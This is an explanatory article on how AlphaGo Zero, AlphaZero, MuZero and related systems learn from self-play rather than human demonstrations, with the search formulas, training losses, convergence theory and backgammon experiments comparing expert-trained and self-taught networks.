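# Machine learning without human training data: AlphaZero, AlphaFold and learning from self-generated experience

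## What it means to learn without human data

In machine learning, training a system "without human data" usually means training it without examples of human decisions. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind, which in 2017 reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go after playing only against itself. It started from random play and improved by trial and error. People often mention it together with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but AlphaFold learned to reproduce structures that scientists had measured in laboratories.

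The phrase "without human data" is also less strict than it sounds. People gave AlphaZero the rules of its games and chose a network whose layout fits a board. For any such system, it helps to ask which human contributions the designers kept or left out.

### Imitation and trial and error

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, is a convenient example because its designers used two kinds of training, one after the other. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

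They began with supervised learning, which means training a model to reproduce given answers to given inputs. The inputs were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server, and the answer for each position was the move the human had chosen. The model was a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It acted as a policy, the part of a system that gives a probability to each possible action. It predicted the human move 57% of the time on positions the team had held back from training.

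The team then used reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. They had a copy of the imitating network play games to the end, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After one day of this training, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated.

The update rules show how close the two methods are. Write p(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and θ for the parameters. Each training step then changes the parameters in proportion to:

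- supervised learning: ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂θ, where a is the move a person chose
- reinforcement learning: z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂θ, where a is the move the program chose and z is the result of the game, +1 or −1

The supervised rule always makes the recorded move more probable. The RL rule makes moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. It uses no expert moves, but it still needs a source for z, the result of the game.

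For AlphaGo, the games came from self-play, in which a system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. The network played against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a pool so that it would not adapt too narrowly to the latest one. Self-play also provided 30 million positions for training a second network to estimate a position's value, meaning how well the game will end from there. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a lookahead method that explores promising continuations and counts how often it tries each move.

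Playing millions of games this way requires a simulator, a program that computes what follows from an action. A Go simulator is short, since it only has to add the stone, remove any captured stones and return the new position. It is also exact, because the rules fully define the game. No comparable simulator exists for proteins. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe physical simulation as a very challenging way to predict structure even for moderate-sized proteins, partly because of the computation it takes.

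Training by trial and error also needs a way to tell success from failure. A verifier is a procedure that automatically checks whether an outcome or answer is correct. Counting territory at the end of a Go game is one example. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used other verifiers to train a language model, a program that generates text. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming, the model's code had to pass a set of test cases.

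### Four things people can supply

When writers call a system free of human data, they generally mean that its designers did not train it on human demonstrations. These are records of what people chose to do, such as expert game moves or written solutions, which a system can imitate.

People can also put what they know directly into a program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, scored a position as a weighted sum of features that people had devised, including the value of the pieces, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. People had set the weights partly by hand. Stockfish also used rules of thumb to decide which moves to skip in its search, and it had an opening book and a table of solved endgames. All this gave the program a great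 deal of human chess knowledge without training it on expert moves. AlphaGo had less hand-built knowledge, but its designers did give the network the outcome of a separate calculation about ladders, which are capturing sequences in Go that can run across the whole board.

Measured data record how the world is. The main example here is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures found by experiment. Scientists choose which protein to study but not what shape it has, whereas a Go player chooses where to place the stone. Determining a single structure can take months or years, and Jumper and colleagues put the total at around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known protein sequences. To supplement these structures, the AlphaFold team used self-distillation, which means retraining a model on its own predictions, usually only the confident ones. A first network predicted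 structures for about 350,000 further sequences. The team then trained the final network, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive.

People also supply the problem itself, including the rules, the reward, the verifier and any questions the system practises on. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists everything that someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game. The program had the rules of Go and a scoring method. Its network matched the grid of the board, and its training used the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. Otherwise it learned from random starting parameters, with no training on human examples. AlphaZero's designers did not use these symmetries, which chess and shogi lack, but they kept a cap on the length of games and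 scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

Three later systems apply related ideas to mathematics and reasoning. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry. The team ran a deduction program on random geometric figures, collected 100 million theorems with their proofs, and trained a language model on them. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines AlphaZero's learning method with Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The third system is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained by RL with the boxed answers and test cases. Both AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero start from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict large amounts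 of data. For language models, that data is mostly text written by people.

| System | Demonstrations | Hand-built knowledge | Measured data | The problem itself | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Moves from games on online Go servers | Ladder calculation and other input features; stone patterns for quick trial games | None | Rules and scoring of Go | Supervised learning, then RL by self-play |
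| AlphaGo Zero | None | Board-shaped network; symmetries of the board | None | Rules and scoring of Go | RL by self-play |
| AlphaZero | None | Board-shaped inputs and outputs; exploration scaled to the number of legal moves | None | Rules of chess, shogi and Go; cap on game length | RL by self-play |
| AlphaFold 2 | None | Network design that reflects geometry, physics and evolution | Protein structures and sequences | Task of predicting a structure; measure of error | Supervised learning with self-distillation |
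| AlphaGeometry | None | Ready-made constructions, such as taking a centroid; algebraic methods | None | Deduction rules and a formal language for plane geometry | Supervised learning on computer-generated proofs |
| AlphaProof | Human-written text, through the pretrained model | Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics | None | About a million problems; Lean's proof checker | RL with search, on a pretrained model |
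| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Web pages and e-books, through the pretrained model | Fixed response format, with a reward for keeping to it | None | Questions with known answers; test cases for code | RL on a pretrained model |

No system in the table did without all four. People defined the problem in every case, and they always built in some knowledge, though for AlphaGo Zero it was very little. (AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, was a larger version of the program that had played Fan Hui.)

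Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold 2 used no reinforcement learning and depended on data that people had collected through decades of laboratory work. This is a little surprising, because when Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented their Go program to the public in *AlphaGo Zero*, they named protein folding among the problems to which "similar techniques" might apply. The AlphaFold 2 team solved much of that problem with supervised learning instead.

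The two systems built on pretrained language models had learned from human text before RL began. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate during RL, the last stage of its training, but its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text included a great deal of mathematical and programming reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

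Some entries could go in a different column. AlphaGeometry's deduction rules are the rules of its game, but they also condense what geometers know. The ready-made constructions are more clearly a human contribution, and Trinh and colleagues say they are the reason the program rediscovered some fairly complex known theorems from random starting points.

### Why designers leave demonstrations out

Silver and colleagues begin the AlphaGo Zero paper by observing that expert data is often "expensive, unreliable, or simply unavailable", and that even reliable data may limit how well a system trained on it can perform. These are four separate claims, and a designer who accepted only one of them might not build AlphaGo Zero.

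If the only problem with human data is that it is hard to obtain, the sensible response is to find an easier source of examples and keep using the demonstrations already available. AlphaGeometry fits this description fairly well. Many human geometry proofs exist, but translating them into a form that a computer can check takes a lot of work, so the team had a program write proofs instead. The language model still learned by imitating proofs. Guo and colleagues similarly say that reasoning steps written out by people are hard to collect at scale.

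If the human examples contain errors, more examples of the same kind will not help. The designer needs a measure of success that does not depend on the expert, such as the result of a game or a test that code must pass. Training can still start from demonstrations. The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human moves and then trained on wins and losses, because the aim was to win rather than predict what a person would play. Guo and colleagues describe an error of omission in written solutions, which often leave out the steps where the solver reflects and checks the work.

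Having no human data is a harder constraint than having little, because the system can't even start by imitating people. The designer then needs a simulator or a verifier, and some way for a system that starts with random behaviour to succeed occasionally. Without a simulator, someone may have to collect real-world measurements. Few of the systems in the table faced a complete absence of human data. Google DeepMind says the obstacle for AlphaProof was scarcity, because people have written few proofs in formal languages. It responded by translating problems from ordinary language into Lean and having the system search for the proofs.

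None of these three arguments is very strong for Go. Records of expert games were plentiful and good enough to train a network that contributed to beating a world champion, so Go is mainly a test of whether human data puts a ceiling on performance.

That claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that imitation alone cannot take a system much beyond the people it imitates. This is plausible because a network trained to match expert moves scores as well for matching the experts' mistakes as for matching their good moves. The stronger version is that human examples limit a system even when reinforcement learning follows. Silver and Hassabis lean towards this version when they write that AlphaGo Zero is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", and Guo and colleagues skipped the usual imitation stage because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning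 might limit exploration.

Results from earlier programs are evidence against a simple form of the stronger version, in which human examples limit a program to human-level play. AlphaGo Lee and the later AlphaGo Master both began from human games. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online. Whatever limit the human examples set, it was well above the level of the best human players. Silver and colleagues even found an advantage in using human examples, because AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy that imitated human moves than with the one improved by RL, although the RL policy was the stronger player by itself. They tentatively suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. A system with no human examples could still end up stronger, but that has to be tested by experiment.

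Another motive concerns hand-built knowledge. Silver and colleagues objected that the best chess programs were so closely fitted to chess that adapting them to another problem would take a great deal of work. A designer who cares about generality will remove handcrafted features regardless of the quality of demonstrations.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A match shows which of two programs is stronger under that match's conditions. Researchers often express the difference in Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point gap means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none, but the programs also differed in their networks, inputs and search, so the score does not show how much the human games mattered. To measure that, researchers have to train the same network with and without human games. Even then, the result applies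 only to the task and amount of training they tested.

Studies of what a program has learned can show that it arrived at openings or concepts familiar to people, or at new ones, though new ones are not necessarily good. In adversarial tests, researchers search for opponents or positions that defeat a strong program, which can reveal weaknesses hidden by its average results. Finding one reliable way to beat the program shows that it has not mastered every position, but a search can also miss weaknesses that exist.

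Outside games, the standards depend on the subject. A proof that passes a formal checker is correct no matter how the system found it, but one success doesn't show how often the system fails. Protein structure prediction has a blind test called CASP, held every two years, in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. The most informative test of a controller trained in simulation is on the real machine, because it can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors.

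Language models are the hardest case to interpret. If RL raises a model's score, the training may have produced a new skill, or it may have made the model more likely to use one it had already learned from human text. Guo and colleagues describe a base model that can already generate plausible solutions, with RL identifying and strengthening the good ones. A sequence model trained only on data it generated avoids this ambiguity because it has no human text to draw on.

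## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from their own games

The original AlphaGo learned from wins and losses, which are a coarse signal. If a player makes 75 moves and wins, the update makes all 75 more probable, including the poor ones, so the better moves stand out only after many games. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues published in October 2017, has a separate training target for every position. It runs a tree search before each move, and its network then learns to predict the search's result. AlphaZero uses the same method with fewer features specific to Go.

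### The training loop

Both programs use a single neural network with two outputs. For a position s, the network computes (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for its parameters. The vector p holds a probability for every possible move. The number v lies between −1 and +1 and predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. Training then goes as follows:

1. The parameters start at random values, so the first network's outputs mean nothing.
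2. The program plays a game against itself. At each turn it runs a search guided by the network. The search produces its own move probabilities, written π, and the program draws its move from them.
3. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules. For every position it stores s, π and z, where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts θ so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
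5. The updated network guides the searches in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero can learn from a network with random initial weights because the rules of the game determine a true result for every completed game. When a simulated line of play reaches the end of a game, the search uses the actual score instead of the network's estimate. The network should therefore learn to judge positions near the end first, because there are few later blunders to obscure the result. Once it can judge those positions, searches from slightly earlier ones become more accurate too.

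### Choosing moves inside the search

The search builds a tree of positions with the current one at its root. For each move a from a position s, it stores three numbers:

- P(s,a), the prior, which is the probability the network gave the move before any search
- N(s,a), the visit count, which is how often the search has tried the move
- Q(s,a), the mean value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, from the point of view of the player choosing it

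Each simulation starts at the root and, at every position, follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum over all legal moves b is the total number of visits to moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is higher for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. U shrinks each time the search visits a move and slowly grows while the search visits other moves from s.

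When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it to the tree and runs the network on it once. The network outputs priors for the position's moves and a value v. The program then goes back along the path, adding one visit to each move and averaging v into each move's Q. It reverses the sign of v for the opponent's moves, since a good position for one player is equally bad for the other.

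For example, suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has run ten simulations, and c = 1. The square root of ten is about 3.16.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

For B, U is 0.3 × 3.16 / 4, or about 0.24. The search picks B next, although the network gave A twice the probability. Suppose this simulation returns a value of 0.10. B's mean falls to 0.25 and its score to 0.45, while A's score rises to 0.38 because the total number of visits has gone up. B is still ahead, but a few more low values would send the search back to A.

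Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, compares this rule with UCT, an older rule without a prior. UCT gives every move with the same number of visits the same exploration bonus, and it must try each move once before comparing them. In Go, that would take about 250 simulations at the root alone. With a prior, the search can ignore most moves until there is a reason to try them.

Plaat also points out that the "Monte Carlo" in Monte Carlo tree search has become a misnomer. The name refers to the random games that older programs played to the end to evaluate a position. AlphaGo Zero instead uses its neural network's estimate of the position's value.

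Silver and colleagues suggest in the AlphaZero preprint that averaging reduces the effect of errors in the network's values. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which passes the value of the best line of play for both sides up to the root of the tree. If the network badly overrates one position, that error can reach the root. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo search averages values over a large part of the tree, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. This may explain why combining a neural network with Monte Carlo search worked in chess, where earlier Monte Carlo programs had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

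### Turning a search into a training example

Suppose that by the end of the search A has received 25% of the visits, B 70% and C 5%. These shares become the network's new target, π = (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). The general formula is:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly π favours the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero sets τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, so it would play B 70% of the time here. After that it sets τ close to zero and always plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that the search occasionally tries a move the network has almost ruled out, though the search can still reject that move if it is bad.

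Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If v was 0.2, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 when the player won and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 when the player lost.

The expression πᵀ log p means the sum of π(a) log p(a) over all moves. With the minus sign in front, it is smallest when p equals π. In the example, it is 1.09 for the network's old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its minimum is 0.75. A training step raises the probability of B and lowers the probabilities of A and C.

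The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c, which is 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero and is unrelated to the c in the search. The term discourages large parameters, which helps stop the network from fitting chance patterns in its data.

The result z appears only in the value term, so if the player chose B and later lost through some other mistake, the network would still learn to prefer B. The original AlphaGo's reinforcement rule would have made B less probable after the same defeat. The new rule is closer to AlphaGo's supervised stage, but the training target is the search's probabilities instead of a human's move. These probabilities contain more information than a single move. A target of (0, 1, 0) would treat A and C as equally wrong, whereas the visit shares keep A as a reasonable alternative.

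### Why training on search results improves play

The loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, a method that dates back at least to Ronald Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming. Policy iteration alternates between policy evaluation, which works out how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement, which changes the policy to choose the moves with the best values. In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy, because its move probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network does alone. The results of finished games are used to evaluate the policy, because they show how well the search-guided player does from the positions it reaches.

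Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had published the same basic idea that May in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called it expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A tree search acts as the expert, and a neural network is the apprentice that learns from it. The search plans for one position at a time, and its results are of little use in others. The network generalizes from many searches, so it can suggest good moves in positions it wasn't trained on. The next search is stronger because it uses the improved network.

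That last step makes the process repeat. Silver and colleagues mention an earlier project on Atari video games that trained a network to imitate tree search. Its search never used the network, so the search stayed the same however well the network learned to imitate it.

How good a target the visit counts provide depends on the number of simulations. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the counts approximate. It is the probability distribution y that maximizes

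Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

Here N is the total number of visits and |A| is the number of moves. The first term favours moves with high values. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when y equals the prior P and grows as y moves away from P. As the search continues, λ shrinks and the prior counts for less. Grill and colleagues proved that the selection rule always picks a move whose current share of visits is no larger than its share in the exact solution, so the visit shares keep moving towards that solution. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the solution more simply as the distribution at which all moves have the same Q + U score.

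For the three moves above, the exact solution after ten simulations is about 0.43 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.04 for C, while the visit shares are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15 (counting one extra visit per move, as Grill and colleagues do for convenience). The exact solution already ranks B highest, but a network trained on the visits would still learn to rank A highest. Grill and colleagues give this lag in the visit shares as one reason why AlphaZero does poorly with few simulations. Another is that a move the search never tries cannot gain from it, however good the move is. Their modified program, which uses the exact solution, reliably outperformed the original in tests on Atari games and continuous control tasks.

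### An opponent of equal strength

Self-play also gives the program an evenly matched opponent, because it plays a copy of itself that gets stronger as it does. A beginner who only plays a champion loses whatever moves they try, so the results give no guidance. Against an equal, the result is uncertain and depends more on how well each side plays. In information theory, the result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that the favourite wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits on average.

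Plaat describes this as curriculum learning, in which the examples go from easy to hard. He argues that it explains why AlphaGo Zero needed days of training where AlphaGo had needed weeks or months. The curriculum probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The original AlphaGo also used self-play in its later stages, and AlphaGo Zero had a better network and a search inside the training loop.

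Difficulty should rise gradually, but the positions at each stage also need to be varied. Successive positions in one game are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order could fit that game and get worse at others. AlphaGo Zero therefore draws each batch of training positions at random from its latest 500,000 games. Random early moves and noise at the root of the search tree add more variety. But if the network and the copy it plays against misjudge the same kind of position, neither exploits the mistake and the results don't reveal it.

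### Which games suit the method

Silver and colleagues describe the approach as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position. Players in Go, chess and shogi also take turns.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one number describes both sides' prospects, and the opponent benefits from finding the strongest reply. The game also has a clear target, minimax play, in which each player does as well as possible against the best replies. Playing this way guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. If the players' interests partly coincide, two copies of the same program can instead settle on a convention that works between them but fails with other players.

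In a game of perfect information, the search can evaluate a position without a record of how the players got there, as long as the position's description includes details such as repetitions. In poker, the value of a hand depends on cards the player can't see and on what each player has inferred from the betting. Good play also involves bluffing, so the best policy may have to be random.

Self-play can fail when players move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that always plays rock can beat its latest copy by switching to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, without ever getting closer to the best policy, which is to choose each option a third of the time.

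Some of these problems have solutions. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (2013) proves that tree search can approach optimal play in zero-sum games with simultaneous moves if it uses a different selection rule, one that is approximately Hannan consistent. This means that in the long run the rule does almost as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. The proof still assumes that players know everything except each other's current choice.

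### What theory guarantees

Policy iteration provably reaches perfect play in a small game with turns and a fixed maximum length. Suppose the program can store the exact value of every position. After one round of improvement, it plays perfectly wherever the game must end on the next move. The values of those positions are then correct, so after another round it also plays perfectly with up to two moves left, and each later round adds one more move. AlphaGo Zero's games last at most 722 moves, so 722 rounds would be enough. However, each round would have to cover every legal position, and there are far too many for any computer.

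Games without a fixed maximum length are harder to analyse. When a single decision-maker faces a fixed environment, each round of policy iteration gives a policy at least as good as the last from every state. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) explains that this argument can fail when one player maximizes while the other minimizes. The paper proves convergence differently, for an algorithm that looks far enough ahead in each round.

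Real programs also have to estimate values from sampled games. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, with enough lookahead, policy iteration still converges when each policy is evaluated from a single sampled run, a case the paper describes as an open problem. Lookahead therefore appears to help stabilize learning as well as strengthen individual moves.

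Given exact rules, Monte Carlo tree search with upper confidence bounds is guaranteed to converge to the minimax value of a position as the number of simulations approaches infinity. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, which is far from that limit.

The closest theoretical study of the whole loop is *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020). Shah and colleagues divided the method into exploring positions, improving the estimates by search, and generalizing them by supervised learning, and found conditions on each part that are sufficient for the method to approach optimal play. Their example meets these conditions with nearest neighbours, which estimates the value of a new position from the most similar stored ones. If d numbers describe a position, the example needs on the order of ε^−(d+4) steps to get within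 ε of the correct values, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10, halving the error would multiply the number of steps by about 16,000. They also proved a lower bound of order ε^−(d+2), so no method can do much better in general.

None of these results applies to AlphaZero's neural network. A change that improves the network's output for one position also alters its output for others, sometimes for the worse, and the program trains only on positions that come up in its own games. There is no theorem that each version of AlphaZero will be stronger than the one before.

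The evidence that learning from self-play usually works is experimental. The AlphaGo Zero team saw steady progress, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that all of AlphaZero's independent training runs reached similar performance. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, although these runs used settings that the team already knew to work. Plaat says that other groups spent a lot of time tuning when they tried to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, and that the reasons for its published settings are not always clear. In 2020 he described a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning as future work.

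### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero's designers supplied the rules of Go, a scoring method, the symmetries of the board and a network structured to match the board's grid. The scoring method has to work on any final position, but human scoring is ambiguous when players stop before settling the borders of their territory. The program therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor rules, which score every final position unambiguously. Its formal matches used Chinese rules.

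The network receives the board as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Sixteen show where each player's stones were over the latest eight positions, and the other shows whose turn it is. The history is necessary because Go forbids certain repetitions. The search also used the board's symmetries, rotating or reflecting each position at random before the network evaluated it. All earlier programs were programmed to avoid filling their own "eyes", the enclosed spaces that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero was not given this guidance and had to learn it from its own games.

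Chess and shogi required several changes:

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| What the value predicts | Chance of winning | Expected result, with a draw counted as 0 |
| Board symmetries | Used in training and search | Not used |
| Network that plays the training games | Best version so far | Latest version |
| Search settings | Tuned automatically for Go | Shared by all three games, apart from the exploration noise |
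| Simulations per move in training | 1,600 | 800 |

Each new version of AlphaGo Zero's network played 400 games against the current best, and had to win more than 55% of them before it could take over playing the training games. Over 400 games, that threshold is about two standard errors above an even score, so few versions would have passed by luck. AlphaZero dropped this safeguard and plays its training games with a single network that it keeps updating. Its success suggests that the improvements were reliable enough without a formal check.

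The network still needed a description of each game's moves. For chess, the designers combined the 64 squares a piece can start from with 73 types of movement, giving 4,672 possible outputs. When Silver and colleagues replaced this geometric description with a plain list of moves, training was only slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly 19 every second. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. To save time, the program resigned games that seemed clearly lost. It played 10% of its games to the end regardless, so that the team could check that it would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

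Silver and colleagues used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, to generate AlphaZero's games and 16 newer TPUs to train its network. Most of the computation went into generating games because each move required hundreds of network evaluations. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. According to the 2017 preprint, the chess program played 44 million games and the shogi program 24 million.

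### MuZero and learning the effects of moves

AlphaZero's search depends on an exact simulator, which most real problems don't have. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the search with a learned one. Their program, MuZero, has three connected parts:

- a representation function, s⁰ = h(observations), which turns what the program has seen into a list of numbers called a hidden state
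- a dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), which takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state
- a prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), which gives move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network

The superscript k counts hypothetical steps from the current position. To look three moves ahead, the search applies g three times without using the rules of the game.

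MuZero trains on sequences of moves that it actually played. It computes the hidden state for one position, then applies g to the next five actions in the record. At each step it compares its predictions with what happened. The predicted probabilities should match the result of the search at that point in the real game, the value should match the later outcome, and the reward should match the one received. The hidden state only has to support these three predictions, so it doesn't need to look like a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one.

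AlphaZero's search used the rules to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero's search uses them only to exclude illegal moves in the current position. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in its games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

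MuZero works without the rules only when planning, although people often describe it as learning without them. A game program still ran every training game, listed the legal moves, applied the chosen ones and determined the winner. MuZero could predict the consequences of its moves incorrectly, but it always received the actual results afterwards. For a robot or a factory, that feedback would have to come from the real world or a separate simulator.

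MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded its strength in Go. In Go, its model was accurate enough to benefit from searches of up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. MuZero also set new records on a standard set of 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. It learned these games without an opponent to provide a curriculum, so self-play is not essential to this way of learning. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, with little gain beyond about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

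The MuZero researchers also used the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* to test how much the search contributed to learning. They kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced the search-based targets with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action directly from experience. This version improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In another test, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, though it did much better with more. This result is a little surprising given the problems Grill and colleagues identified with small searches, but it comes from a single game with few actions. Six simulations would cover a far smaller fraction of the moves in Go.

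A version of MuZero called MuZero Reanalyze also learns from old games by searching their positions again with the latest network, which gives better training targets without any new play. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, about a hundredth of what the main version used, it reached a median score of 731% of the human testers' level. The best earlier method with the same amount of experience had reached 431%.

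## Experiments that compare training with and without human data

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero became very strong without human games, but this does not prove that leaving those games out made them stronger. Few experiments isolate the effect of the training data, and in the most famous matches the opposing programs differed in several ways.

### Backgammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM ran one of the earliest close comparisons, using backgammon. Two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. They can hit an opponent's lone checker to send it back, or build blocks to slow the other side. Each turn has 21 possible dice combinations with about 20 legal moves for each, so a program can't look far ahead and has to judge positions well.

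Tesauro's program Neurogammon learned this judgement with a neural network trained on the choices experts made in recorded games. The network's inputs included hand-made features that encoded concepts experts use. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

His next program, TD-Gammon, learned from self-play by a method called temporal difference learning. After each move, the method compares the network's new estimate of the result with its previous one, and adjusts the parameters w to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one:

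w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

Here Y_t is the estimate at move t, α sets the size of the step, and ∇_w Y_k is the change in the parameters that would raise the estimate for position k fastest. λ controls how much of each correction applies to earlier positions. With λ = 0.7, the value Tesauro used in his first experiments, a position five moves earlier receives about 17% of the correction. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}.

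A match between Neurogammon and TD-Gammon would not separate the effect of the training data from that of the hand-made features. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, therefore trained networks whose only input was the position of the checkers. Some learned from more than 15,000 positions with experts' choices and others learned from self-play. He tested them over 10,000 games each against Gammontool, a commercial program:

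| Player | Input | Source of training data | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert-trained network | Board only | Experts' choices | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | Board and hand-made features | Experts' choices | 65% |
| Best self-taught network | Board only | Self-play | 66.2% |
| Self-taught network with features | Board and Neurogammon's features | Self-play | 73% |

For comparison, Tesauro estimated that a human beginner would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, a decent intermediate player 60% and an expert 75%. The best self-taught network also beat the best expert-trained one by 55% to 45% over 10,000 games, a margin far too large to be luck. It also played as well as Neurogammon, without any of Neurogammon's features.

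However, the best self-taught network trained on hundreds of times more positions than the expert-trained networks. It had about 200,000 games of at least 50 moves each, or some ten million positions. Its advantage may have come from having more examples rather than better ones.

Another reason Tesauro suggested is that experts like to build blocks, so a network that imitates them gets into complicated blocking positions that it can't evaluate properly. The self-taught network preferred to run and attack, and it had practised the kinds of position that this strategy led to.

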